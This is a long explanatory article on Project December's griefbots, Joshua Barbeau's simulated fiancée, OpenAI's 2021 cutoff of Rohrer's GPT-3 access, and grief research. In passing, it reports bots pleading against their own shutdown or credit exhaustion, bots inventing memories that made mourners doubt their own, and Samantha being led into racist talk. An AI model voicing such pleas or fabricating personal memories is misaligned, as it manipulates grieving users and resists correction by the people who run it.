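# Project December, simulations of the dead, and OpenAI's 2021 withdrawal of Jason Rohrer's GPT-3 access

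## What was Project December, and how did it imitate a dead woman?

Project December is a website where people hold typed conversations with artificial characters. Jason Rohrer, a video game designer in California, opened it in the summer of 2020 and ran it on language models from OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later made ChatGPT. In the early hours of 24 September 2020, Joshua Barbeau, a 33-year-old freelance writer in Ontario, used the site to build a chatbot that wrote like his late fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died in 2012. He talked with it through that night and more sparingly over the following months. Jason Fagone's *The Jessica Simulation*, a three-chapter article published in the San Francisco Chronicle on 23 July 2021, told the story. Within weeks, OpenAI demanded changes to the site, Rohrer refused them, and he lost access to GPT-3, the model behind Barbeau's bot.

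A chatbot made to talk like a particular dead person is called a griefbot, or a deadbot, deathbot, thanabot or generative ghost. People have drawn two separate arguments from Barbeau's griefbot, one about whether such simulations help or harm the bereaved and the other about whether a model's developer should decide what other people build with it. Both arguments depend on an understanding of what the bot was, and some of the press coverage got that wrong.

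### Predicting the next word

A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting which words are likely to come next. In a summer 2021 interview on the programming podcast CodeNewbie, Rohrer explained this with the unfinished sentence "I was hungry, so I went into the kitchen and peeled myself a". Most people would continue with "banana", "orange" or "apple", and nobody would say "tennis shoe". The model gives a weight to each of the about 50,000 words in its vocabulary, and nearly all of the weights are close to zero.

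It gets those weights from training. The training program has the model guess each next word in an enormous body of text, then compares the guess with the actual word. If the model favoured "Twinkie" and the text has "orange", the program adjusts the numbers inside the model so that "orange" scores a little higher in such a sentence and "Twinkie" a little lower. Nobody programs in rules of grammar. According to Fagone, GPT-3's training text was half a trillion words of web pages, books and Wikipedia. After training, a user supplies an opening, called the prompt, and the model extends it one word at a time.

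OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released it in stages, holding back the full version for fear of abuse. That November, it published the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), along with its code. Anyone could then download and run it without OpenAI's permission. Running it well took a graphics card that Rohrer priced at $7,000 to $10,000, so he rented servers from Amazon instead.

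GPT-3, which followed in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger, and outsiders could not download it. OpenAI kept it on its own servers and offered access through an API, a paid connection that lets an outside program send text to the model and get text back. In June 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for this: the income would pay for its research, few outsiders could afford to run models of that size, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Project December offered both models. Rohrer had his own copy of GPT-2, but he first reached GPT-3 through a borrowed login, and all conversations with it passed through OpenAI.

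### From completion to conversation

A text completer drifts off its subject when it writes without human input. Rohrer's example was a recipe for banana cream pie that begins with eggs, sugar and butter and by the end has the cook grinding up a mouse. He found that short turns largely fixed this, because in a dialogue a person writes something every couple of sentences and brings the text back to the subject.

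Neither model had a special mode for conversation, so Rohrer had to give it a document that looked like a dialogue and let it continue the text. The document opened with the seed text, which consisted of a paragraph saying who was talking to whom and one sample line in the character's voice. Samantha, the site's friendly companion, and C41N, a villain bent on destroying humanity, could both run on the same GPT-3, with only a few lines of seed text to distinguish them.

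When a user types a line, the site adds it to the end of the document and sends the whole document to the model, including the seed text and everything both sides have written so far. The model returns a continuation. Rohrer's code trims it, cleans it up, shows it to the user as the character's reply, and adds it to the document for the next turn. The model stores nothing between turns, so anything the character seems to remember is in the transcript, half of which the user writes.

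Rohrer had to write code to correct two faults in GPT-3's dialogue. GPT-3 tended to continue both sides of a conversation, so he filtered out the lines it wrote for the user. It also tended to repeat itself. If a character has answered "I don't know" twice, the most likely continuation is a third "I don't know", because repetition in human writing usually leads to more repetition. Rohrer therefore barred a character from exactly repeating its own last line or the user's. This rule applied only to whole lines, so it could not catch loops within a single line, such as the long string of kisses and hearts in one of the Jessica bot's greetings in March 2021.

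He also had to decide how adventurous the replies should be. Temperature is the setting that controls how often a model picks a word other than the likeliest one. If the model gives a word the probability *p*, then at temperature *T* the program picks that word with a probability proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. Rohrer's made-up weights for the kitchen sentence were 50 percent for "banana", 25 for "orange" and 12 for "apple". Leaving all other words aside, the choice works out like this:

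| Temperature | banana | orange | apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 19% | 4% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2.0 | 46% | 32% | 22% |

At a temperature of zero, the same prompt always gives the same answer, and most people find the result dull. Rohrer set the temperature at 1.0, where the program picks each word at random, using the exact probabilities the model assigns. Each pick becomes part of the text and affects every later pick, so two bots started from the same seed text soon diverge, and one might be tender while the other is cross.

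The last constraint, which Rohrer could not remove with code, was the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. When a transcript grew longer than the window, the site had to trim some of the history before sending it. A user who gave a name at the start could usually get the model to repeat it a few sentences later, but Rohrer said the name was lost after another ten minutes.

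### Credits, and why the bots died

These conversations were expensive to run because OpenAI charged for both input and output, and each reply of a sentence or two required resending the conversation's history. Rohrer had a warning in the example of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used the same models, whose creator had at times faced computing bills of $20,000 a month for free demonstrations. Rohrer wanted users to know the price before they started, and he did not want charges to add up during an intimate conversation.

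An account cost $5 and came with 1,000 credits, and before each chat the user decided how many to give the bot. A short reply from GPT-2 used one credit and a longer one two or three. GPT-3 used credits six times as fast. A life indicator started at 100 percent and fell as the bot's credits ran down. At around 20 percent, visual static began to cover the bot's words, and at zero the chat ended permanently with a message saying that the "matrix", the site's word for a bot, was dead.

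Even so, the margins look thin. A short GPT-3 reply cost users six credits, or three cents at the sign-up price. Rohrer recalled OpenAI's rate as about six cents per thousand words, so three cents would have covered about 500 words, including both the conversation history and the reply. If he had the rate right, a long conversation cost him more than it earned.

Mitchell (2022), in *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*, describes Project December's setting as a fictional 1982 computer terminal belonging to "Rhinehold Data Systems", with the user cast as a professor and given hardly any instructions. Users could do little besides type, whereas AI Dungeon let players edit, undo and regenerate whatever the model wrote. The credit limit on a bot's life began as a budget but became part of the drama. When users asked for a way to extend a dying bot's life, Rohrer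 instead added a "kill" command that ended a bot early, returned the unused credits and gave the bot a last word. Mitchell, who studies games at the National University of Singapore, argues that this awkwardness creates an emotional connection and also pushes people to think critically about the technology. Barbeau's case supports the first claim better than the second, since he stopped mentioning the software within minutes of starting.

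He chose GPT-3 for the Jessica bot and gave it 1,000 credits, which cost about five dollars. Rohrer estimated that 100 credits bought about 16 short GPT-3 replies, so the bot could give about 160. The first conversation used 45 percent of the credits, or roughly 72 replies. By March 2021 the indicator was at 33 percent, which implies about 35 more replies in five months and leaves about 53, perhaps 20 of them before the static set in. These are estimates, and the one for the first conversation is probably low. Longer replies would have used up the credits faster, but the Chronicle article alone prints some fifty of the bot's lines from that conversation, so either Fagone printed most of it or credits bought more replies in September 2020 than at the rates Rohrer quoted a year later.

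Barbeau decided early on never to make a second Jessica bot. He thought that restarting her like a video game would "cheapen the whole thing", and because of the temperature setting, a new bot might have said hurtful things. Fagone concludes that a bot's death was in this sense final. That was true on the site, but Rohrer chose to make it so, and GPT-3 did not require it. Because the character consisted entirely of text, anyone could have continued the conversation by sending a saved transcript back to the same model, using as much of it as fit in the context window.

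### What Barbeau typed in

Barbeau had already been disappointed by the site's Shakespeare and Samantha, but was happier with a Spock he built from a few lines of *Star Trek* dialogue. He then spent an hour writing a paragraph about Pereira. It gave her dates of birth and death, called her a "free-spirited, ambidextrous Libra", mentioned her belief in astrology and numerology and her theory that coincidences are connections too complex to understand, and said that she loved her boyfriend very much. It ended by introducing a conversation between a grief-stricken Joshua and Jessica's ghost. Fagone left one sentence out of the published version at Barbeau's request. In *The Simulation of Jessica*, Nieman Storyboard's annotated edition of the article, Fagone explained that Barbeau did not want strangers to enter the same text and make their own copies of her.

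Barbeau put together the sample line in about a minute. He had kept all of Pereira's texts and Facebook messages, and Fagone told Apple News that Barbeau joined together a few that sounded strongly like her. Rohrer remembered the result as only a line or two long and thought it was a good choice. Beginners tended to paste in long blocks of text, and the bot then answered everything at similar length.

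Barbeau wrote a prompt, which left the numbers inside GPT-3 unchanged, whereas training a model changes them. Newshub's *Man creates $5 AI bot to chat with dead fiancee* (2021) mistakenly reported that he used Pereira's old messages "to train the software", and IFLScience's *Project December* (Felton, 2021) likewise described users feeding text to the algorithm "to train it". The mistake is easy to make, because Project December's own menu labelled the page "CUSTOM AI TRAINING" and Rohrer himself talks of people training their own personalities. Barbeau used the same GPT-3 as everyone else, and most of Pereira's messages were never entered into it. Everything specific to her in the bot's replies had to come from one paragraph, a few of her old messages and whatever Barbeau typed during the conversation. The rest was a guess at how a loving young woman, or a ghost, might write.

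### What came back

The transcripts appear to be real, and Fagone checked them more carefully than most reporters would. Barbeau supplied them as image files, which he said he had exported from the site and not altered. Rohrer examined the files and found the marks of a genuine export. A skilled forger could have faked those marks, so Fagone sought more evidence, as his notes to *The Simulation of Jessica* (2021) describe. With Barbeau's permission, Rohrer opened the account data, which he normally left alone to protect his users' privacy. It showed when Barbeau had created the bot and included the last 200 words of his most recent chat, still held in a buffer. Those words matched the image files down to the punctuation. The exact match covers only the end of one conversation. For the long first night, the evidence is the look of the files, the account details and Barbeau's consistency over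 ten or twelve interviews. Fagone also built his own bots to make sure that the site could hold conversations of this kind, including one of the television cook Ina Garten that produced a workable dinner recipe.

Some of the replies startled Barbeau. He asked where she felt she was, and the answer began "Everywhere and nowhere", which he thought was just what Pereira would have said. The bot interrupted solemn moments with a joke or a tongue-out face, as she had. When he wrote that he was lost because she was not there to hold him, it replied "Can't you hold yourself?", and he recognised her in that too.

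Other replies were plainly wrong. Early on, the bot said she did not like magic, which Pereira had adored. When Barbeau told it that she had died, it answered that this didn't sound right, although the seed text gave the date. It called her sister "our daughter". When he asked for her childhood nicknames, it made up three. In March, he told it that months had passed since their last chat, and it expressed doubt, which is unsurprising because nothing in the transcript marked the gap. Barbeau could not delete any of these replies. He gently corrected the bot and carried on, and his corrections became part of the text used to generate the next reply. The bot's confusion reminded him of Pereira in her last illness and did not spoil the illusion for him.

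Fagone writes that the bot gave accurate details of shared memories that Barbeau had not put in, and cites an exchange about the dead woman's long walks in Ottawa. The printed lines support him only weakly. Barbeau first writes that she loved walking, and the bot agrees at length. When he writes that she listened to the rapper DMX, the bot adds Tupac, another rapper. This was correct, but Tupac is also about the likeliest name to follow. Fagone is more cautious in his later notes. He allows that the resemblances may have been coincidence, or that Barbeau may have been unconsciously prompting the answers he wanted, and says he doesn't know. Rohrer compared the bots to magnetic poetry and thought that half of the meaning came from the reader.

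The replies were apt, but the way Project December produced them makes them poor evidence that GPT-3 had captured a particular person. The sample could have supplied the jokes and the emoji, and Barbeau supplied the facts. The line that most impressed Fagone, "If you need to cry more, you can", required no knowledge of Pereira, and the half a trillion words of human writing used to train GPT-3 contain a great deal of consolation. Another user who tried the same thing with a dead relative reported weaker results.

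Barbeau never claimed that it had. He knew throughout that he was typing to software and described the exercise as a trick he was playing on himself. Years earlier, a grief therapist had asked him to write letters to Pereira, but they had done little for him because he never got a reply. The simulation answered him, and he wept during the first night. By the following March he felt calmer and more hopeful, and he gave the simulation part of the credit. His guilt at outliving her seemed to be fading, though he still had money worries and lived in the same basement apartment. This is one man's account of himself, and there is no way to tell how he would have felt that spring without the bot. Pereira's family agreed to the article but had mixed feelings about the whole thing.

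Soon after the article appeared, Barbeau answered questions on Reddit, and Felton quotes his answers. Barbeau wrote that his aim had been to find pieces of the real Jessica "locked away in my memory and heart", and that the first night had brought back things he thought he had forgotten. Less than 10 percent of the bot's life remained. He did not want to run it to the end, and he no longer felt much need to talk to it.

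## Why did OpenAI end Rohrer's access?

OpenAI withdrew Rohrer's access to GPT-3 because he was running an open-ended chatbot service on it and refused to monitor how people used it. This explanation comes mostly from Rohrer. OpenAI made nobody available for the Chronicle's article and did not reply to The Register, the technology news site whose interview with Rohrer other outlets drew on. But the company had published rules for GPT-3, and his account can be partly checked against them.

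### What the rules required

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 as a private beta, and only people it had admitted could use GPT-3 until after the dispute with Rohrer. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) dates the end of the waiting list to 18 November 2021, eleven weeks after Rohrer received his final notice.

Developers admitted to the beta still had to pass a production review before releasing an application to the public. OpenAI considered whether it supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. In *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, Tingiris (2021) warned that OpenAI judged every application case by case and that developers could only find out whether theirs would be approved by applying. According to Packt's *Going live*, an extract from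 the same handbook, an application counted as live once it served more than five people, even if they were colleagues or private testers. A developer who went live without approval could lose access immediately, without warning, and perhaps permanently.

Project December seems to have been in breach from the start, regardless of what its bots said. One of Rohrer's overseas Twitter followers had sent him a login for the beta programme, which, according to *The Jessica Simulation*, he wasn't supposed to have. In the summer of 2020 he used it to connect GPT-3 to a website that anyone could join for $5. He later told CodeNewbie that the work had been possible only "by virtue of flying under OpenAI's radar", which suggests that OpenAI had not reviewed and approved it.

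Project December would probably have failed a review anyway. In its published answers on the API, updated on 18 September 2020, six days before Barbeau built his bot, OpenAI singled out applications that allow "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts" as especially open to misuse. It listed features that would make such an application safer, including content filters, restrictions on who could use it, limits on length and topic, and active monitoring. Project December had some of these limits by accident, since credits made the text finite and fairly expensive, and Rohrer's code kept replies short. But users could invent any character they liked, which is hard to reconcile with a limit on topics, and Rohrer deliberately did not read their conversations. In the same document OpenAI said that it ended access for applications with "insufficient guardrails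 to limit misuse by end users", the ground it used for the cutoff about a year later.

### The rules for chatbots

OpenAI had stricter guidance for chatbots, but posts on its developers' forum show some confusion about how strict it was. In the thread *Safety guidance*, a developer asked about an open-ended chatbot called Raven. Adam-OpenAI, apparently an employee, replied that open-ended chatbots were "a disallowed use case". Someone objected that the documentation was milder. It banned flirtatious, romantic and sexual bots outright, but only required friendship bots with open topics to meet a very high bar, such as reliably keeping the conversation to a few named subjects. The next official-sounding reply agreed that the bar was high.

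I doubt the difference mattered much in practice, since a bot that reliably keeps to a few subjects is no longer open-ended.

A question-and-answer entry on the forum also ruled out using the API for open-ended conversational AI, because people might become attached to the bot, misuse it, or turn to it for medical or legal advice.

The participants in the Raven exchange quote detailed requirements for chatbots from a document they call the "Use Case Guidelines". The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) shows that the company added detailed case-by-case requirements on 12 March 2021 and renamed the document on 15 November. The exchange therefore most likely took place between those dates, a period that includes the dispute with Rohrer, though it could have come shortly after the cutoff.

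Other developers found the rules as frustrating as he did. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, one complained that a change in the guidelines had disqualified an application halfway through development. A reply, evidently from OpenAI, quoted the company's list of risks. A bot might give false information in a medical emergency, persuade people to accept racist or sexist ideas, encourage self-harm or incite violence. Limiting chatbots to a clear business purpose or some other definite value to the user was supposed to reduce those risks. Someone objected that a character in a game misleads nobody, and Rohrer might have said much the same of his fictional 1982 terminal. But another developer in the thread had built a general-knowledge bot without content filters and asked it whether a racist word was racist, and the bot repeatedly answered that it was not.

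None of this means OpenAI was hostile to companion bots from the beginning. VentureBeat listed Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend, among the products that tested the API before its launch.

### The demands and the refusal

The Chronicle published its article on 23 July 2021. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) misdates it to July 2020, two months before Barbeau built the bot. The wrong date makes it seem that OpenAI tolerated the site for a year after the publicity, but Futurism also reports that the company raised its concerns within days.

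Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity after the Chronicle's article drew attention to the site. It is unclear whether his request or the article prompted the company to look closely at Project December, but its press office, at least, already knew that the Chronicle was working on a story. According to Futurism's retelling of The Register's interview, OpenAI worried that people would train bots to be racist or overtly sexual, and The Register had found that Samantha could be made to talk that way.

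Rohrer gave his fullest account of the demands to CodeNewbie, after the article and before the cutoff. He said he had received a warning that he "pretty much needed to halt operations" unless he recorded and monitored all conversations and flagged some. Futurism adds that the monitoring was to be automated and that OpenAI wanted him to "dilute" the project to prevent misuse. Neither account makes clear what a diluted Project December would have looked like. Judging by the chatbot guidelines, it would have had to limit its characters to a few approved subjects, which would hardly be possible on a site where users write their own characters.

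He also described two harms that OpenAI had raised with him. In one, a depressed person asks a bot whether to commit suicide, the bot says yes, and the person does it. In the other, someone who cannot decide how to vote asks a bot and follows its advice. Rohrer called the first horrible and thought the second silly. It is plausible that OpenAI raised the suicide example, because it closely matches the risk of self-harm in the company's documentation. The only source for the voting example is Rohrer's recollection.

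He refused, mainly on privacy grounds. He told The Register that a conversation with a bot was "the most private conversation you can have", because no other person takes part in it. The chats were not completely private, since the text passed through OpenAI's servers and Rohrer could open the end of a chat, as he had for Fagone. Monitoring would still have been a real change, because a person or program would have routinely checked the conversations.

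Rohrer also told The Register that the idea of these chatbots being dangerous "seems laughable". A few weeks earlier, the Chronicle had quoted him calling GPT-3 "potentially dangerous" and "morally questionable". Fagone links those remarks to the possibility that users would lose themselves in the simulation, so Rohrer may have taken some dangers more seriously than others.

On 1 September 2021, forty days after the article, Rohrer posted a screenshot of an email from OpenAI and called it "Samantha's death sentence". He wrote that he had never dealt with "such a group of unimaginative, uncurious people". Reports of the decision differ. The Next Web (2021), in a column that dismissed the project as snake oil, wrote that OpenAI had decided not to renew his access, while Futurism described an ultimatum followed by a cutoff. Rohrer lost access to GPT-3 within days. By 11 September, he was writing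 that even he could not talk to Samantha.

That day Rohrer also accused OpenAI, in a post that Gadgets 360 (2021) reproduced, of searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that matched, "to make sure she remains dead forever". Such a search was technically possible and could have found matches, because anyone with access to GPT-3 could have recreated Samantha from a few lines of seed text. But Rohrer's post is the only evidence that OpenAI did this.

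### Did OpenAI object to simulating the dead?

Nothing on record shows that the Jessica bot led OpenAI to end Rohrer's access, although Futurism's headline suggests that it did. Jessica and Samantha were separate characters with separate seed texts, though Futurism and Gadgets 360 both treat the Jessica bot as a customised Samantha.

The objections that Rohrer reported from OpenAI concerned racism, sex, suicide and voting. On CodeNewbie, he talked at length about Barbeau, about whether simulations of the dead were creepy or exploitative, and about OpenAI's demands, but he never connected the demands to the simulations. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not tell him to stop people from simulating their dead relatives, since he was angry with the company and would have had every reason to mention it.

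The known guidelines contain no such ban either. A reply in the forum thread *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?* quotes the closest rule, which bars applications that mislead users into believing a human wrote the responses, but Barbeau knew he was typing to software. OpenAI's worry about attachment clearly applies to griefbots, but it applies to Samantha too.

The most likely explanation is that a griefbot brought Project December to OpenAI's attention, and that OpenAI then objected to an unmonitored service where a bot could be anyone and talk about anything. People inside the company may also have disliked how Barbeau had used the service, but none said so publicly.

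### Project December without GPT-3

OpenAI could not close the website by withdrawing GPT-3, because Rohrer still had GPT-2 and had already connected GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, before the cutoff. Samantha ran for a while on these weaker models and was less convincing. Rohrer then decided to shut her down himself.

Judging by the posted dialogue, Rohrer had broken the news to Samantha while she still ran on GPT-3's text predictions. She first offered him "a listening ear", as if the bad news were about him. When he explained that OpenAI was shutting her down, she answered, "Nooooo! Why are they doing this to me? I will never understand humans." The reply made good headlines, but it was also a likely continuation of a dialogue in which a man tells a warm, friendly character that she is about to die.

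The fate of Barbeau's bot is less certain. It ran on GPT-3, which the site could no longer use for its replies once Rohrer lost access. Rohrer might have moved the bot to another model, but there is no report that he did, or that Barbeau tried to speak to it again. The loss may have been small for Barbeau, since he had planned to leave the bot's remaining life unused and his exported transcripts did not depend on OpenAI.

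Someone in the middle of such a conversation could have lost much more. Pereira's sister Amanda had raised the problem in an email to the Chronicle before the dispute began. "What happens if the A.I. isn't accessible any more?" she asked, and she wondered whether the user would have to grieve again, this time for an AI. Users knew about the credit limit when they started, but they had no warning that a company they had no dealings with could end the conversation before their credits ran out.

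Project December later made simulating the dead its main attraction, for $10. On his home page, last updated on 2 December 2024, Rohrer advertises it with the words "Simulate the dead. Available now." and offers "the world's most sophisticated AI" without naming a model. The notice is two years old, so it does not establish that the service still runs in late 2026. Rohrer had once been surprised that anyone would use his site this way, but his wife told him that she had thought of it a month before he showed her Barbeau's transcript, and had kept quiet because she knew he would try it. She did not say that Barbeau had done anything wrong, but she thought that selling such conversations would exploit people's grief.

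## Do simulations of the dead help or harm the people who use them?

Most griefbot users interviewed by researchers say the experience helped them. But the researchers interviewed small groups of willing users. They did not measure users' grief before the griefbot conversations began, or compare users with mourners who had no griefbot. Philosophers who disagree about griefbots are therefore arguing largely about their likely effects, and about whether some uses would be wrong even if they brought comfort.

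### Keeping a bond with the dead

Older accounts of mourning, often traced to Freud, held that the bereaved must detach themselves from the dead before they can form new attachments. In 1996 the grief researchers Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman argued instead that a lasting inner relationship with the dead can be part of healthy mourning, a view known as continuing bonds. In this view, the mourner accepts the death but keeps working out what the relationship means, perhaps for life.

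In *Communing with the dead online*, the philosophers Krueger and Osler argue that a griefbot can support such a bond more actively than a grave or a photograph can. People who are close develop what they call habits of intimacy. For example, someone tells a partner about an unkind remark at work, and the partner's outrage, or more charitable reading of the remark, changes how it feels. When the partner dies, the survivor loses the person who would have helped them cope with the loss. A bot that answers in a familiar style might restore some of those conversations and their calming effect, and let the mourner share a little of the present with the dead. Krueger and Osler claim this only for some mourners, and their evidence comes mostly from press interviews with friends of Roman Mazurenko, whose friend Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot from his messages after he died.

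Barbeau used the Jessica bot in much the same way. Fagone reports that after an ugly online quarrel with friends, Barbeau told the bot about his day. The bot replied that his friends had their own journey and he shouldn't stress about their decisions, and he relaxed at once. Almost anyone could have given him that advice, but he had wanted to hear it from Pereira.

He also had things to say to her. In November 2012, when her doctors still expected her to live at least six months, he went to visit friends ten hours' drive away. She got worse while he was gone, and by the time he reached the hospital in Toronto she was on life support. He spent the next month at her bedside, angry with himself for missing what might have been their last chance to talk. Grief researchers call this unfinished business, and it is probably the strongest reason to think a griefbot could do something a photograph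 can't.

For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues interviewed ten mourners, nine men and one woman, who had turned to chatbots of their own accord. The interviews lasted 65 minutes on average. Xygkou-Tsiamoulou's doctoral thesis, *Exploring Companionship and Social Connectedness* (2024), gives a fuller account of the same study. The researchers advertised on social media and on Reddit forums, including one for Project December. Rohrer helped them recruit participants and obtain chat logs, as did Kuyda, who by then ran the companion chatbot Replika.

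Five of the ten had simulated a dead person. The woman talked to a simulation of her father late at night, when she was alone and did not want to wear out her friends and family with the same subject. A man who had never been close to his father used Project December to have the conversations they never had, and was touched when the bot offered to pray for him. Another man had programmed his own bot from conversations with his late father, and now used it mainly for his daughters. When the older girl asked it something it could not answer, he explained.

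Five of nine participants said they had reached closure after using a chatbot, but only three of the ten said they had regained their ties with family and friends. These figures are hard to apply to griefbots because they include the five people who used Replika as a friend or romantic partner. The most dramatic testimonial, "I believe she saved my life", came from a widower with a Replika partner, whom Xygkou-Tsiamoulou does not count among those who simulated the dead. She also reports questionnaire scores for depression and quality of life, but only one per person on each, so readers can't tell whether anyone improved. Seven of the ten thought a chatbot should supplement therapy, and the woman who had simulated her father found talking to friends and family more effective.

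### Dependence and denial

Lindemann (2022), in *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’*, starts from much the same psychology but is far more worried. In ordinary mourning, on her account, a relationship between two living people becomes an inner presence that the mourner cannot lose. A griefbot keeps part of the relationship outside the mourner, in a product that somebody else controls. Lindemann calls the result a pseudo-bond. A woman who needs the product to feel close to her grandmother cannot easily give it up. She will probably pay more if the price rises, and she may buy a T-shirt because the simulated grandmother says it would look gorgeous on her.

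Lindemann also worries about denial. A man who messages a bot whenever he would once have messaged his father knows his father is dead but never quite has to live without him. She thinks this could stall grief that would otherwise have run its course, though she says she had no empirical evidence of such an effect.

Project December's prepaid credits, which limited each bot's life, reduced the commercial part of this danger, because Rohrer had little reason to keep anyone talking. Lindemann recommends limited rather than constant use. But the limit could also distress users. Barbeau had once watched a Samantha bot beg him to save its life as its credits ran out, which disturbed him even though he was not fond of Samantha. He did not want to see that happen to a bot named Jessica Pereira, so he rationed their conversations. Lindemann expects that a mourner who depends on a griefbot and suddenly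 loses it could feel returned to an earlier stage of grief, which is close to what Pereira's sister Amanda feared.

Later interviews suggest that users are at least aware of the risk. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a griefbot for between one month and two years. One likened the bot to a crutch that could support her for a moment. Another was afraid to treat the bot as his dead friend because he did not want to be hurt again when he discovered it was "just an AI". Many limited how absorbed they let themselves become. This awareness offers some protection, but people often continue habits they know are bad for them.

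Lindemann proposes that regulators consider treating griefbots as medical devices. Providers would have to prove that their bots were harmless and that they helped people with prolonged grief disorder, a condition in which intense grief disables someone for many months or years. According to Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, it affects roughly one in ten bereaved people. Only people diagnosed with the disorder could use a griefbot, under professional supervision, and the newly bereaved could not use one. Lindemann argues against an outright ban by citing a South Korean mother with prolonged grief who met an avatar of her dead daughter in virtual reality. The mother found the meeting both distressing and comforting, and said afterwards that she could finally say goodbye. Lindemann acknowledges that this was a single scripted encounter, whereas a griefbot is open-ended and always available.

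The proposal also depends on there being a griefbot company to regulate. Of Li and Lan's 26 users, 17 had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, either alone or with other software. They didn't need a specialist service, because a general chatbot can imitate a grandmother if someone describes her. A rule for medical devices could restrict what companies advertise and sell, but it would hardly stop people from using general chatbots this way.

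### Does a griefbot replace the dead?

Some philosophers think a griefbot could be wrong even if it made the mourner feel better. Adam Buben, whom Krueger and Osler quote, distinguishes recollection, which keeps a mourner aware of what death has taken away, from replacement, which tries to overcome or ignore the loss. A photograph is a form of recollection, but Buben fears that an interactive copy of the dead person is a form of replacement.

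Patrick Stokes, also quoted by Krueger and Osler, gives two reasons why replacement would be wrong. It uses the dead as a means of comforting the living, and it implies that they were never irreplaceable and that the mourner loved whoever filled a certain role. He compares a memorial profile to a stuffed pet, and a talking avatar to a new pet of the same breed with the old one's name. Krueger and Osler see a tension between the two reasons. To say that a bot made from someone's messages uses that person is to identify the person with the messages, which suggests that the person is replaceable. Drawing on the philosophers Shelly Kagan and Michael Cholbi, they also worry that a perfect substitute would deprive mourners of grief, which hurts but is a fitting response to loss and can teach people who they are without the person they have lost.

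Krueger and Osler agree that replacing the dead would be objectionable, but they doubt that users are doing it. A griefbot offers only what they call thin reciprocity. The mourner can tell it about their day, but it has no day of its own to describe in return, and the mourner notices this. They also compare the conversation to make-believe. People have always imagined what a dead parent would say, and using a bot is a more elaborate way of doing so. One of Xygkou's participants said something similar: "I just wanted to pretend it was really him."

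The first of these replies is weaker than it looks, because a language model can easily invent a day's events. In the March 2021 conversation, the Jessica bot said it was tired after a long day's work as a hostess. When Barbeau asked what it was hosting, it described a restaurant where he would see her and remember his childhood. He was charmed, but took it no more literally than before. Knowing that he was talking to software protected him, and the bot's lack of a life mattered only because he kept it in mind. Stokes accepts that Mazurenko's friends did not really believe his bot had replaced him, but asks what would stop people from slipping into that attitude as the technology improves.

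Li and Lan's interviews point to a danger that does not depend on any such belief. One woman showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The bot answered that it had been very windy that day, and that the girl had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not remember this and began to wonder whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up, even though she knew that her grandmother was dead and that she was talking to a program.

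Users also idealised the people they remembered. One woman corrected the bot when it did not sound like her father, telling it that he had never talked to her that way. Yet she also said that she would gradually forget how stern and stubborn he had been, because she didn't want him to be like that. Mourners idealise the dead without bots too, and interviews cannot show how much the bots added. But a bot built from chosen memories repeats those memories and leaves out the rest. This is closer to Buben's fear than mistaking software for a person would be, because a kinder version of the father may gradually replace the real one.

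Griefbots also make mistakes, which Li and Lan found often reminded users that they were talking to software. Krueger and Osler likewise see the bots' imperfection as a benefit, because it encourages mourners to adjust to the death. If they are right, better software will weaken this safeguard. According to Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Rohrer has since added a long-term memory to Project December that lets a bot recall summaries of earlier conversations. Barbeau's bot did not register that months had passed between chats, but a newer one might ask how those months had been.

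A designer might try to prevent confusion by having the bot speak about the dead person instead of as that person. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), Manning, Sullivan and colleagues tested this with 16 people who had lost a relative or friend. Each participant spent about 20 minutes with a bot that spoke in the first person as the deceased and about 20 minutes with one that described the deceased in the third person. The order varied. A researcher pasted each message into ChatGPT and checked the reply before passing it on, so each reply took a minute or more.

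Participants generally preferred the first-person bot. One said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another found it almost too real and preferred the third-person version, which felt less like an impersonation. But participants often treated the two bots alike, calling the third-person bot "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it had introduced itself as speaking about their grandparent. They cared more about tone than facts. For one man, a single greeting that his stepfather would never have used spoiled the conversation. Switching to the third person therefore seems to be a weak safeguard for users who want to talk to a particular person.

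Many of the 16 participants worried about reliance on the first-person bot, though more for other people than for themselves. One woman found her conversation deeply meaningful but thought her brother could get addicted to asking a bot for answers that would never be enough. She may well have been right, and a study of volunteers is unlikely to include people like him.

### How much the interviews can show

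These interview studies are enough to show that some people find comfort in a griefbot while knowing exactly what it is, and that a griefbot can make someone doubt a memory. They cannot show how often either happens.

If griefbots seriously harmed one user in ten, a random sample of five users, the number in Xygkou's study who had simulated the dead, would include nobody harmed 59 percent of the time. With 26 users, as in Li and Lan's study, the figure falls to about 6 percent, so their study would be fairly informative if the sample were random. But they recruited on social media, among people who discuss digital mourning, and required at least a month of conversational use, which excluded anyone who was badly upset on the first evening and never went back. Xygkou-Tsiamoulou likewise met no mourner who had failed to connect with a chatbot, and thinks this may be because she recruited people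 who were already using one. Manning and colleagues avoided that problem by giving participants bots to use, but only for 40 minutes, which is too short for dependence to develop.

To find out whether griefbots help on balance, researchers would need to measure grief before and after use, over many months, and compare users with similar mourners who had no bot. Li and Lan wrote in 2026 that the long-term clinical effects "remain unclear", and Manning and colleagues also called for longer studies.

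### Christi Angel and the reply from hell

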